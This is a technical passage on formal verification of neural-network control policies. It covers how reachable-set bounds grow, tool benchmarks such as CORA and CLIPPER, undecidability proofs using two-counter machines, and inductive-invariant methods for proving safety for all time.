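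The shape of the sets can cause the same growth even if the analysis of the network is exact. Suppose a system with two state variables rotates its state by 45 degrees at every step, and the tool stores only boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The smallest such box that contains a rotated square has sides √2 times as long as the square's. The next step rotates that box, including its empty corners, and the sides grow by √2 again. After ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the true set. This growth is known as the wrapping effect.

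Memory in the policy is another source of growth. Hosseini and colleagues give a recurrent network with inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and a stored value z, which starts at 0 and follows the rule

z(t) = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z(t−1)).

z stays at 0 because x₂ − x₁ never exceeds x₁ + x₂, but interval bounds allow z to rise to 1, 2 and 3 over the first three steps. Interval bounds can therefore prove z ≤ 2 at step 2 but not at step 3, while the MILP encoding proves it at both.

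### Keeping the sets tight

The most direct remedy is to keep the link between x and u. The linear bounds from single-decision verification do this if the tool passes them through the environment as well as the network. For |x| ≤ r they are ReLU(x) ≥ αx and ReLU(−x) ≤ 0.5r − 0.5x. Substituting them into the running example's update gives

x' ≤ (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25r + 0.2.

With α = 1 the right-hand side is at most 0.5r + 0.2, the same as in the true system, so a bound of 0.4 stays at 0.4. With α = 0 it is at most r + 0.2, which reaches the bad states at step 8. The tuning of α, which only tightened a number in the single-decision case, here decides whether the bound grows at all. (With α = 1, the set after the step is no larger than the set before it, and this is the test that can turn set propagation into an all-time proof.)

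Richer set shapes serve the same purpose. A zonotope represents every variable as a weighted sum of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. In the running example, x = 0.4a and u = −0.4a, so x + 0.5u = 0.2a, which still includes the policy's correction. Every disturbance adds another unknown, so over a long run the tool has to merge some of them, which loses precision. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of the unknowns. JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach describe the plant's behaviour with Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an error interval. The polynomial preserves most of the dependence between variables, but Zhang and colleagues note that the errors still accumulate over time.

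Another remedy is to split the starting set and analyse each piece separately, but this helps little in the running example. The crude analysis turns an interval with centre c and radius ρ into one with centre 0.5c and radius 1.5ρ + 0.2. Even if each piece is a single point (ρ = 0), the disturbance widens it over five steps to radii of 0.2, 0.5, 0.95, 1.6 and 2.6, and the bound enters the bad states at step 5 instead of step 3.

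Splitting the current set again before each step works much better. With pieces 0.1 wide, the new bound is 0.5r + 0.25, which never exceeds 0.5, so the tool needs at most ten pieces. But ten pieces per variable would mean a trillion pieces for a system with twelve variables, such as the competition's quadrotor, so a practical tool has to choose its splits carefully.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, tested both kinds of splitting in their tool CLIPPER on two benchmarks, limiting each run to 96 pieces. When CLIPPER could also split the states at later steps, the final sets were 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than when it could split only the starting set, but the runs took 15 to 25 per cent longer.

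Zhang and colleagues' tool DeepNNC avoids the intermediate sets by treating the state at time t as a function of the starting state. It runs the system from selected starting points and uses a limit on how fast the function can change (a Lipschitz constant) to bound its values in between, so no over-approximation carries over from one step to the next. On their benchmarks, it was on average 37 times faster than Sherlock and 56 times faster than Verisig 2.0. However, their general limit on the rate of change grows exponentially with time, and the search is nested, with one level per state variable. The model also has no disturbances. The tool estimates the rate of change locally, and if an estimate is too low, the resulting bound may be wrong.

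Finally, training can make a policy easier to verify. The navigation benchmark described by Sasaki and colleagues includes two networks of the same size. One was trained in the standard way, and the other with a procedure that updated the weights using whole sets of possible states instead of individual points. CORA needed repeated splitting and 412 seconds to verify the standard network, but only 2.3 seconds to verify the other.

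### The horizons that tools reach

CLIPPER combines the two approaches. Like bounded model checking, it builds one large graph with a copy of the network and the plant for every step, but it bounds the graph by propagation instead of encoding it as a MILP. A quick pass keeps only a box for each step. Where a box is too loose, CLIPPER computes linear bounds on that step's state in terms of the starting state and all the disturbances so far, which preserves the links between steps. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits a state or a neuron and tries again.

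Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 round of the competition, with horizons of 10 to 50 steps. They count 10 as solved, six of them because CLIPPER proved the specification. In the other four the specification is false, and they count the problem as solved because CLIPPER computed a reachable set. CORA was next with eight. CLIPPER was between 3.5 and 1,000 times faster than two earlier tools that encode the whole run as a MILP, on the four problems those tools support. On a 20-step problem with a cart and a rotating weight, CLIPPER took 0.7 seconds, while the earlier tools took 562 and 984.

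The competition's 2026 report has results for CORA on mostly the same problems. The next table compares CORA with CLIPPER on problems where the specification holds. It also includes the cart-pole problem, which was not in the CLIPPER experiments.

| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA, continuous time | CLIPPER, discrete time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 0.5 s |
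| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 20 | proved, 9.0 s | proved, 0.7 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | proved, 8.0 s | proved, 79 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | proved, 5.2 s | proved, 3.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | proved, 33 s | inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Navigation, standard network | 4 | 30 | proved, 412 s | proved, 865 s |
| Navigation, robust network | 4 | 30 | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 106 s |
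| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | not tested |

The two columns are not directly comparable because the experiments used different computers and modeled time differently. CORA's competition runs treat the plant as moving continuously between control updates, while CLIPPER's version jumps from one update to the next. This difference can change whether a specification holds. CORA proved three other specifications in continuous time, two for the cart with the rotating weight and one for a pendulum, that fail in the discrete version. CORA also could not reach a verdict on the quadrotor in the discrete version. A proof for T steps therefore applies to a particular model of time as well as a particular horizon.

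CLIPPER's slower results on the unicycle and navigation problems are probably due to wrapping, the error added by enclosing a rotated set in a box. CLIPPER reports boxes, and in these problems the set of possible states rotates as the vehicle turns. CORA uses zonotopes, which can rotate with the set. CORA has more trouble with large systems. In the discrete-time comparison, it failed on the airplane problem, which has twelve state variables, and the attitude-control problem, which has six. CLIPPER handled both.

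The number of steps and the number of variables do not reliably predict how hard a problem is to verify. The docking problem has four variables, 40 steps and a linear plant. Sasaki and colleagues report that its simulated runs look stable, yet CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". The cart-pole run is more than ten times as long, but CORA completed the proof, probably because the policy pulls nearby states together as it balances the pole, which counteracts the growth of errors. However, the proof covers a starting set with only 40 per cent of the specified width in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6 per cent of the specified volume.

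The count of 2^(kn) patterns can also overstate the size of an exact search, because the exponent depends only on the neurons whose state is still in doubt. There may be few of these when the network is small and the set of states is narrow. On the unicycle problem, whose network has 500 neurons, CLIPPER's first pass found only seven that could be either on or off. It never split on a neuron in any of the competition problems, because most of the looseness in the bounds came from the plant. Wider sets leave more neurons in doubt, however, so loose bounds can also slow an exact search.

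Fewer steps can be checked when the networks are larger. Akinwande and colleagues describe an emergency-braking system that acts on camera images, which a second network generates. Cai, Fan and Bak had earlier divided the system's states into 10,000 cells and joined several control steps into one network to find which states the system could reach from each cell. They could join at most three steps, or 0.15 seconds of driving, which left 39 per cent of the cells neither proved safe nor shown to be unsafe.

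These results fit the assessment of Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification*, that closed-loop tools perform much worse as the horizon or the system grows.

### Step k + 1

A successful check of the first k steps does not show that the property holds at step k + 1, so increasing k would not prove that it holds at every step, even with unlimited computing time.

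No fixed k is enough for every system, as the running example shows with the policy switched off. Its update is then x' = x + w, and its largest starting state is 0.4. For any k, let the disturbance be at most 1.6/(k + 1). The state stays below 2 for k steps, so the check passes, but it can reach exactly 2 at step k + 1. With k = 7, the disturbance bound is the 0.2 used so far. With k = 999,999, it is 0.0000016, and a check of almost a million steps would pass a system that can fail at the next one.

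Hosseini and colleagues therefore list bounded checking as a way to refute "always" claims but not to prove them. A bounded check can prove an "eventually" claim by showing that every run reaches the goal within k steps. Refuting the claim requires an infinite run that never reaches the goal, such as one that repeats a loop like Aurora's. Finding no loop among the first k states doesn't rule out a longer loop or an infinite run that never repeats a state.

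If a system has a finite number of states N, checking k = N − 1 steps is enough to decide whether it is safe, because the shortest run to a bad state never visits the same state twice. This bound doesn't apply when the state includes positions and speeds, which are real numbers. Computers store them with finite precision, but four 64-bit variables can still give up to 2²⁵⁶ states, which makes the bound too large to use in practice.

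A short check can prove that a requirement holds at all times if its starting states include every state the system can reach. For Aurora, Eliyahu and colleagues allowed every possible input as a starting state, since a congestion controller has to handle any traffic conditions. One of their safety requirements was that Aurora lower its rate whenever its recent history shows heavy packet loss. With k = 1, which in their numbering means a single decision, whiRL found an input that violates this requirement because the rate stays the same. If it had found none, the requirement would have held at every later step too, because the starting states already included every state Aurora could reach.

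## Why no algorithm can settle every unbounded case

Checking more steps never turns a bounded result into an all-time one. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide all-time safety for every closed loop built from piecewise-linear parts, a class that includes every ReLU policy with a linear plant. Their theorems concern linear temporal logic, which combines linear inequalities on the state with words such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually". Verification is decidable for properties that cover a fixed number of steps, meaning that one algorithm gives the right answer in finite time for every system and every such property. It becomes undecidable once a property may use "always" or "eventually" without a limit on the number of steps.

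### A fixed horizon leaves finitely many cases

A property with a fixed horizon combines statements of the form "after i steps, c·x ≤ d" using "and", "or" and "not". A violation of such a statement is a run of i steps that ends with c·x > d, which a MILP can describe with finitely many on/off choices. An algorithm that tries every combination of these choices therefore always stops, but it may take very long because the problem is NP-complete even for one decision.

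Hosseini and colleagues then combine the answers for the separate statements, but these answers don't always determine whether the whole property holds. In the running example, every run satisfies "x(1) ≤ 0 or x(1) ≥ 0", although neither half holds for every run. Encoding the negation of the whole property in one MILP fixes this, and the theorem still holds because that MILP is still finite.

An "always" with no time limit would need a copy of the variables for each of infinitely many steps. This does not by itself make the problem undecidable, because a short argument can sometimes cover all the steps at once, as it did for the running example. Proving undecidability requires showing that an algorithm for all-time safety would also solve a problem that no algorithm can solve.

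### A policy that runs a program

Proofs that no such algorithm exists usually rely on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Hosseini and colleagues use policies with memory in their proof, because recurrent networks can simulate any computer. They also point out a mistake in an earlier proof for policies without memory. That proof built a step function out of ReLUs, which is impossible because a step function jumps from 0 to 1 and ReLU networks are continuous.

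*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) gives a proof for memoryless policies that avoids this problem. The proof uses two-counter machines, which are simple computers with a numbered list of instructions and two counters, c₀ and c₁, that hold whole numbers from 0 upwards. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it (unless it is already 0), jump to another instruction if a counter is 0, or stop the machine. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that the halting problem is undecidable even for these machines.

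The state of the closed loop is the triple (p, c₀, c₁), where p is the number of the current line. The policy reads this triple and outputs the machine's triple after one more instruction. The plant only copies the output, x' = u, so each pass through the loop executes one instruction.

To do this, the network has to detect which line is current. For each line ℓ, a small group of neurons, or gadget, outputs a = 1 if p = ℓ and a = 0 if p is any other whole number. One formula with this behaviour is

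a = ReLU(1 − ReLU(p − ℓ) − ReLU(ℓ − p)).

For ℓ = 3, p = 3 gives 1, p = 2 gives ReLU(1 − 0 − 1) = 0, and p = 5 gives ReLU(1 − 2 − 0) = 0. Because the function is continuous, it also takes values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 at p = 2.5, but p is always a whole number.

A second gadget carries out the instruction on line ℓ, with a as its switch. For the counter c₀, the following formulas work:

- Add 1: p' = p + a and c₀' = c₀ + a.
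- Subtract 1: p' = p + a and c₀' = ReLU(c₀ − a).
- Jump to line m if c₀ = 0: p' = p + a + (m − ℓ − 1)z, where z = ReLU(a − c₀).

If a = 0, all three leave the state unchanged. In the jump, z is 1 only if the line is current and the counter is 0, and then p' = ℓ + 1 + (m − ℓ − 1) = m. (These formulas are a compact variant of Schilling and Zimmermann's gadgets.)

Consider a program with three lines:

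- Line 0: add 1 to c₀.
- Line 1: if c₁ = 0, jump to line 0.
- Line 2: stop.

From (0, 0, 0) the state goes to (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and so on. At (1, 5, 0), the gadget for line 0 is off and outputs (1, 5, 0) unchanged. The gadget for line 1 has a = 1 and z = ReLU(1 − 0) = 1, so p' = 1 + 1 + (0 − 1 − 1) = 0 and it outputs (0, 5, 0). The network adds the two outputs and subtracts one copy of the input, which gives (0, 5, 0), the correct next state.

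If we define the bad states as those with p = 2, this system is safe for all time. If line 1 tested c₀ instead of c₁, the counter would be 1 at the first test, the jump would not happen, and the system would enter a bad state at step 2. In general, the loop reaches a bad state exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that decided all-time safety for every such loop would therefore decide the halting problem.

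Some of these loops are safe, but their safety is very hard to prove. For example, a program can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it finds one. The corresponding policy is safe, but any proof of its safety also proves the theorem, which mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove.

The construction needs only a simple control loop, with one starting state, no disturbance and a plant that adds no dynamics of its own. Schilling and Zimmermann's network has three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. Only the width of its layers grows with the length of the program. The network does not need to be deep either, because Schilling and Zimmermann also place the six hidden layers side by side in one wide layer, so that seven passes round the loop replace one pass through the original network. A 1 moving round seven extra cells tracks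 the passes, and states count as bad only on every seventh pass. In this version, the number of inputs also grows with the program.

### What a search can still find

For many plants, an algorithm can eventually find a violation if one exists. It checks whether the system can reach a bad state in 0 steps, then in 1, then in 2, and so on. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that each check finishes if the plant switches between finitely many linear rules, as some models of adaptive cruise control do. If the system is safe, however, the search never ends. Problems with such an algorithm are called semi-decidable.

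No sound method can eventually prove every safe system safe. If one could, we could run it alongside a search that eventually finds any violation. One of the two would always stop, which would decide the halting problem. So every sound method must return "unknown" or run forever on some safe systems. Each method has infinitely many such exceptions, because a finite number could be added to the method as a list.

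The same reasoning shows that some safe ReLU policies have no inductive invariant that avoids the bad states and is a finite union of polyhedra with rational coefficients. If every safe system had such an invariant, a program could confirm the safety of every safe system by checking these unions one by one until it found the invariant, but no program can do that.

No algorithm can compute a horizon that is always long enough either, because a bounded check up to that horizon would then decide all-time safety. *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, by Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, studies systems x' = σ(Ax), an early neural-network model in which σ cuts each variable off at −1 and 1. Some of these systems reach 0 from every starting state within a fixed number of steps. Without the cut-off, a system with n variables that does this needs at most n steps, but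 with the cut-off there are infinitely many n for which some system needs more than 2ⁿ steps. The same holds if any other computable function replaces 2ⁿ.

### Bounded states and finite precision

The counters can grow without limit, but the problem is undecidable even when the states stay within a bounded region, as the position of a cart or the speed of a car does. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon (1994), in *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems*, showed that piecewise-linear maps with only two variables can simulate any computer. Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016), in *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability*, state that, as a consequence, no algorithm can decide for every continuous piecewise-affine map (linear pieces plus constants) on the unit square whether it ever takes a point from one region into another. ReLU networks can compute all of these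 maps, so the problem is undecidable even for policies with two inputs, a plant that copies the policy's output, and states that never leave the square.

These simulations store the machine's memory in the digits of a number instead of its size. In the encoding that Blondel and colleagues use, a string of 0s and 1s becomes a base-4 fraction with the digits 0 and 2. The string 1, 0, 1 becomes

2/4 + 0/16 + 2/64 = 0.53125.

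A string that starts with 1 gives a number of at least 0.5, and one that starts with 0 gives at most 0.25. This gap lets a continuous function treat the two cases differently. Computing 4x − 2 removes the leading 1 and leaves 0.125, the code for 0, 1. Computing x/4 + 1/2 puts a new 1 in front. The numbers stay between 0 and 1, but each extra symbol takes two more binary digits. Blanc and Bournez (2023) observe in *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* that such encodings either use arbitrarily large integers or place different configurations arbitrarily close together.

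A digital controller can do neither, because it has finitely many states. If the model of the plant also uses finite precision, an algorithm can in principle check every state of the loop, but even four 32-bit variables have 2¹²⁸ possible states. Other algorithms can avoid listing the states, but Bazille and colleagues show that the problem remains hard in the worst case. Their results for continuous piecewise-affine maps with at least two variables are below.

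| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does the system reach the bad region within T steps? | NP-complete |
| Does it ever do so, if each step rounds down to a multiple of 2⁻ⁿ? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does it ever do so, with exact arithmetic? | Undecidable |

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and the known algorithms for its hardest problems take exponential time. Finite precision thus makes all-time safety decidable, but the computation can take too long to be practical. Rounding only the controller's numbers does not guarantee decidability, because the plant's position and speed are still real numbers.

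### Systems that tolerate small disturbances

A computer that keeps its memory in the five-hundredth digit of a number would fail under the slightest disturbance. *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems* (Asarin and Bouajjani, 2001) describes a folklore conjecture that undecidability comes from this kind of sensitivity and never occurs in "real" systems. Some theorems support part of this conjecture.

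Suppose an extra perturbation of size up to ε can shift the state at every step. In the running example, the largest possible state then levels off at 2(0.2 + ε), so the system stays safe for any ε below 0.8. If the original disturbance can be as large as 1 instead of 0.2, the largest possible state without the extra perturbation goes from 0.4 to 1.2, 1.6, 1.8 and so on, approaching 2 without reaching it. This system is safe for all time, but an extra perturbation of 0.001 at every step takes the largest possible state past 2 at step 10.

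*A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) reports Martin Fränzle's 1999 theorem that safety is decidable for robust systems in a bounded region. The survey calls a system robust if it is either unsafe or still safe under perturbations of some size ε > 0. Asarin and Bouajjani prove a similar result for several kinds of system, including piecewise-affine maps.

The algorithm in Blanc and Bournez's proof runs two searches side by side. One simulates the system and looks for a violation. The other covers the region with finitely many small balls and draws an arrow from one ball to another whenever the system might make that move, allowing for some error. If no path of arrows leads from the start to the bad states, the system is safe. Otherwise the second search starts again with smaller balls. If the system is safe with a margin, the balls eventually become small enough for this search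 to succeed.

When the search succeeds, it also yields an invariant with a margin, a set that the system cannot leave even under the extra perturbation. In the running example, [−1, 1] is such a set, because one step from it leads to at most 0.7, which leaves a margin of 0.3. With the disturbance limit of 1, the search with balls would never succeed, because any allowance for error lets the system reach 2. A direct proof still shows that the system never leaves the open interval from −2 to 2, since if |x| < 2, then |x'| < 1 + 1 = 2.

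No algorithm can always tell whether a system is robust, which limits how much robustness helps. Under the survey's definition, every system that is not robust is safe. An algorithm that could always test for robustness would therefore make safety decidable. A system that failed the test would be safe, and Fränzle's theorem would apply to any system that passed. This would contradict the undecidability results for bounded regions.

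The definition of a small perturbation also matters. Asarin and Bouajjani show that reachability under arbitrarily small noise is still undecidable in general. The noise only changes which answer a search can confirm, from "reachable" to "unreachable". In *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems*, Henzinger and Raskin (2000) instead count a run only if it belongs to a bundle of similar runs with slightly different timing. Reachability remains undecidable under this definition for systems that switch between modes and whose variables change at rates within given intervals. Their proof encodes each computation as a bundle instead of a single run, so it does not depend on infinitely precise timing.

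Robust systems can still be hard to verify. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (Blanc, 2026) proves that the problem can be PSPACE-complete even when the system tolerates perturbations of size 2^(−q(n)), where n is the input size and q is a polynomial. The problem is equally hard for rounded arithmetic.

### Proofs for particular policies

These theorems do not rule out an all-time proof for a particular policy. Undecidability means that no single algorithm works for every system, but it does not show how common the hard cases are among trained policies, which nobody designs to run programs. Even loops built from two-counter machines can be easy to verify. In the three-line program above, for example, c₁ starts at 0 and no instruction changes it, so line 1 always jumps back and the program never stops.

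Hosseini and colleagues also obtained all-time results for trained policies, in a piecewise-linear model of the cart-pole task. For a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons, their tool took at most 12 seconds to prove that the pole stays within 4.5 degrees forever, and it also proved three looser limits. For a policy with a single layer of 16 neurons, it found a violation of each of the four limits in less than three seconds. The results for a third policy, with 32 neurons, are inconsistent. The tool reports a proof for 4.5 degrees but no verdict for 6 or 18 degrees, although a pole that stays within 4.5 degrees also stays within 6 and 18.

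## Finding a set the system never leaves

An all-time proof needs an argument in which the number of steps never appears. The usual argument rests on an inductive invariant, a set of states I that satisfies three conditions:

- Start: I contains every starting state in X₀.
- Closure: if x is in I and w is in W, then the next state f(x, π(x)) + w is also in I.
- Safety: I contains no bad state.

These conditions imply time-unbounded safety by induction. The initial state x(0) is in I by the start condition. If x(t) is in I, then x(t+1) is also in I by closure, whatever the disturbance. Every state of every trajectory is therefore in I, and by the safety condition none of them is bad.

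In the running example, the starting set |x| ≤ 0.4 is itself an inductive invariant, since 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4. More generally, the interval |x| ≤ r is closed if 0.5r + 0.2 ≤ r, which means r ≥ 0.4, and it is safe if r < 2. Any r with 0.4 ≤ r < 2 therefore gives a proof.

A single-decision verifier can check closure. The network N in the query consists of the policy followed by the environment's update, P is the condition that x is in I and w is in W, and Q is the condition that the next state is outside I. If the verifier finds no counterexample, I is closed. The query contains one copy of the policy, however long the system runs.

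Every safe system has an invariant, because its reachable set satisfies all three conditions. Finding one that a computer can describe and check is difficult. No algorithm can do this for every safe system, so a common approach, according to *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020), is to search only among sets of a chosen form.

### Coarse enough to close, tight enough to be safe

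The largest candidate is the set of all states that are not bad, but this set is usually not closed. For example, a car one metre behind another and 10 metres per second faster has not crashed yet, but it will. Such states have to be removed, and then so do the states that lead into them.

The smallest candidate is the reachable set, but computing it exactly may take forever. Suppose the running example starts from |x| ≤ 0.1 instead of 0.4. The bounds after each step are 0.25, 0.325, 0.3625 and so on, approaching 0.4 without reaching it, so a program that runs until the sets stop growing never finishes. If the program rounds each bound up to a multiple of 0.1, the sequence becomes 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, and the program finds an invariant after three steps. Rounding up to a multiple of 2 would also stop the growth, but the resulting set would include a bad state.

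A larger set also leaves more margin for error in the verifier's bounds. If |x| ≤ r, the linear bounds from the earlier sections, with slope α, bound the next |x| by (1 − 0.5α)r + 0.2, which is at most r only if r ≥ 0.4/α. With α = 0.5, the verifier can't show that |x| ≤ 0.4 is closed, because it computes a next bound of 0.5, but it can show that |x| ≤ 0.8 is closed. With α = 0.2, it would need r ≥ 2, and no safe interval is that large.

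The shape of the set matters as well as its size. Many simulators update a position p by p' = p + τv, where v is the speed and τ the length of a step. Any box of positions and speeds that allows positive speeds has a corner where p and v are both at their largest. One step from that corner takes p out of the box, and no policy can prevent this because the action only affects later positions. So no box of this kind is an invariant for these systems, though a region without that corner can be.

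### Growing a set from the starting states

Bacci and colleagues build their invariant forwards from the starting states. They set X(0) = X₀ and repeatedly compute a set X(t+1) that contains every state reachable in one step from X(t). They stop with a proof at the first k for which

X(k) ⊆ X(0) ∪ X(1) ∪ … ∪ X(k−1),

provided that none of these sets contains a bad state. The union on the right is then closed. A step from X(i) leads into X(i+1), which is part of the union if i < k − 1. A step from X(k−1) leads into X(k), and the test has just shown that this lies in the union too. This kind of calculation is called a fixpoint iteration, since it ends when another step adds nothing new.

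If some X(t) touches the bad states, the procedure stops without a verdict. It can also run forever.

Each X(t) is a union of template polyhedra. A template is a finite list of directions, and a polyhedron is defined by one number per direction, the largest value the set reaches in that direction. The user fixes the directions in advance, and the method computes the numbers. For a state (x, y), the directions x, −x, y and −y give a rectangle. Adding x + y, x − y, −x + y and −x − y gives an octagon. A template can leave out some variables, and the polyhedron then extends to infinity along them.

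One optimisation problem yields each number. The policies in these experiments choose among a few discrete actions by taking the action with the highest output. For a polyhedron X′ in the current union, an action a and a direction δ, the method maximises δ·x′ over all next states x′ that satisfy these constraints:

- the current state x is in X′;
- the observation is g(x) plus a permitted sensor error;
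- the network gives action a the highest score on that observation;
- x′ is the state that f produces from x and a, plus a permitted disturbance.

With ReLU networks and linear dynamics, this is a MILP that represents the neurons with the big-M encoding described earlier. Solving it for every direction in the template gives one new polyhedron. If no state in X′ leads the network to choose a, the constraints have no solution and that action adds no polyhedron. A template of eight directions and two possible actions therefore require at most 16 MILPs per polyhedron at each step. If the environment switches between rules, as when a ball hits the ground, the method also treats each rule separately.

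This calculation treats the policy and the environment together, using the same state x to determine both the action and the next state. The spurious combinations that ruined the crude analysis of the running example therefore cannot occur within a step. The method loses precision only afterwards, when it replaces the exact set of next states with a polyhedron.

For nonlinear dynamics, Bacci and colleagues replace the function with a table. They enclose the relevant variables in a box, divide it into cells, and use interval arithmetic to bound the function's output on each cell. For sin θ with θ between 0 and 0.4, a table with two cells might be:

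| If θ is between | then sin θ is between |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0.2 | 0 and 0.199 |
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.198 and 0.390 |

The MILP has one extra integer variable per cell and a constraint that makes exactly one cell active. Within the active cell, the output can take any value in that cell's interval. This is sound because the interval always contains the true value. Smaller cells make the approximation more precise but the MILP larger. The table has finitely many rows, so the template must bound every variable that appears in a nonlinear equation.

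### Two cars and three templates

The cruise-control problem shows why the choice of directions matters. The front car, "lead", drives at a constant 28 metres per second. The policy controls the rear car, "ego", which either accelerates or brakes at 1 metre per second squared in each 0.1-second step. The six state variables are the position, speed and acceleration of each car.

Rectangles fail because they bound the two positions separately. Suppose ego always follows 10 metres behind lead, and lead is between 140 and 150 metres along the road. Ego is then between 130 and 140. The smallest rectangle around these states also includes the state with both cars at 140, which is a crash. In the experiment, the rectangles grew to include states where the distance was zero, and the procedure stopped without determining whether the system was safe.

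Octagons include the direction "lead's position minus ego's position", so they preserve the gap and avoid the false crash. But they also bound each vehicle's position. Lead moves 2.8 metres at every step, so each new octagon covers a stretch of road that no earlier one covered, and the inclusion test never succeeds even though the traffic situation stays the same.

The custom template has eight directions, which bound four quantities from above and below: the distance between the cars, their relative speed, lead's speed and ego's acceleration. Lead's speed is constant and ego's acceleration has only two values after the first step, so in effect the template describes distance and relative speed. It places no limit on the cars' positions, so a single polyhedron covers the whole road. The iteration stops when the distance and relative speed return to values that the union already includes.

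A template can still be wrong for a particular policy. If ego brakes at every step, the gap eventually grows without limit, and so does the template's upper bound on distance, so the iteration never ends. Yet this policy is safe once ego has slowed to lead's speed, because braking keeps the system in the set of states where the gap is positive and ego is no faster than lead. Forward iteration with this template cannot produce that set.

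### What the experiments proved

Bacci and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with a limit of 300 seconds per policy. The policies had two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, or 32 each for the bouncing ball. The bouncing-ball policies had to keep the ball bouncing by hitting it downwards. For cart-pole, a state was bad if the pole's angle exceeded 12 degrees, and the template was an octagon over the pole's angle and angular velocity. The last three columns are averages over the successful proofs.

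| Task | Template | Proved safe | Steps until closed | Polyhedra | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | rectangles | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, noisy sensors | custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.001 s steps | custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
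| Cart-pole, 0.02 s steps | custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

In every case, the sets closed, on average, in fewer steps than one training episode. For cart-pole the average was 27 or 100 steps, while episodes lasted up to 8,000. So a proof for all time can require less computation than a bounded proof covering one episode.

A policy that the method fails to prove safe may still be safe. When the sensors had errors of up to 0.05, the method proved five of the cruise-control policies safe. Bacci and colleagues write that only a few "retained safety", which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. Sensor noise can make a policy crash, but it also enlarges the computed sets, which makes safety harder to prove. The method returns "safe", returns an inconclusive answer, or runs out of time, so a failed proof could have either cause. A search for actual crashes among the other 17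 policies would have helped.

The cruise-control figures as printed also conflict with the proofs that 20 policies are safe. The starting region includes a gap of 30 metres with ego travelling 8 metres per second faster than lead. Braking at 1 metre per second squared, ego needs 8 seconds to match lead's speed and closes about 32 metres in that time, so even a policy that always brakes would crash. A misprint in the starting region or the braking rate seems more likely than an error in the proofs, but the exact model behind the proofs is uncertain.

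The cart-pole proofs concern only the pole. They allow the cart to travel any distance, so they do not show that it stays on the track. The template also leaves the cart's position and speed unbounded, although both are inputs to the policy. The encoding of the network needs a constant larger than any value a neuron can take, and such a constant may not exist if an input is unbounded. Strictly, the argument then covers only states in which the neurons stay below the chosen constant.

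As a baseline, Bacci and colleagues tried an approach that analyses the network alone. It computes the ranges of observations for which the network can choose each action, then uses these ranges as rules in a model of the environment. This failed on every instance because either the computed sets reached the bad states or time ran out. A likely reason is that using a separate range for each observation loses the relation between them. Whether ego should brake depends on its distance and speed together, so the range of distances at which it might accelerate overlaps heavily with the range at which it might brake, and the model has to allow both actions in the overlap.

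People who understood the tasks designed the templates for cruise control and cart-pole. For cruise control, they left out absolute position because it is irrelevant to a collision. One template worked for all the policies for a task, so the design work is done once per environment, but a new environment may need a new idea. Bacci and colleagues list automatic refinement of the abstraction as future work.

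### Starting from every state instead

Hosseini and colleagues run two searches at once. Their policies have memory, so the same cart position can lead to different actions depending on what the policy observed earlier. The invariant therefore has to be a set of pairs, each with an environment state and a memory state.

One search works forwards from the starting pairs and uses the same inclusion test that Bacci and colleagues use. If the sets are exact, their union is the reachable set. Every invariant must contain that set, so Hosseini and colleagues call it the minimal invariant.

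The other search starts from M(0), the set of all pairs that the model allows, and computes M(t), the set of pairs that are possible after t steps from any pair in M(0). These sets never grow. M(1) lies inside M(0) because M(0) already contains every pair the model allows, and taking one more step from both sets shows that M(2) lies inside M(1), and so on. If some M(t) contains no bad state, then every trajectory is safe from step t onwards, wherever it began. A bounded check of the earlier steps from the real starting states completes the proof. Hosseini and colleagues call the resulting invariant maximal.

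Suppose the running example allows states with |x| ≤ 5. One step reduces the bound to 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 = 2.7, and a second reduces it to 1.55, which is below 2. The system is therefore safe from step 2 onwards wherever it starts, and if it starts with |x| ≤ 0.4, the first two states are safe too. The method works even for the starting set |x| ≤ 0.1, whose exact forward sets never stop growing. But it fails if the system can get stuck in a bad state. If a fallen pole stays down, every M(t) contains states with a fallen pole, even if the policy never drops a pole that starts upright.

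Both searches work with MILP or with bound propagation, but only MILP can show that a system is unsafe.

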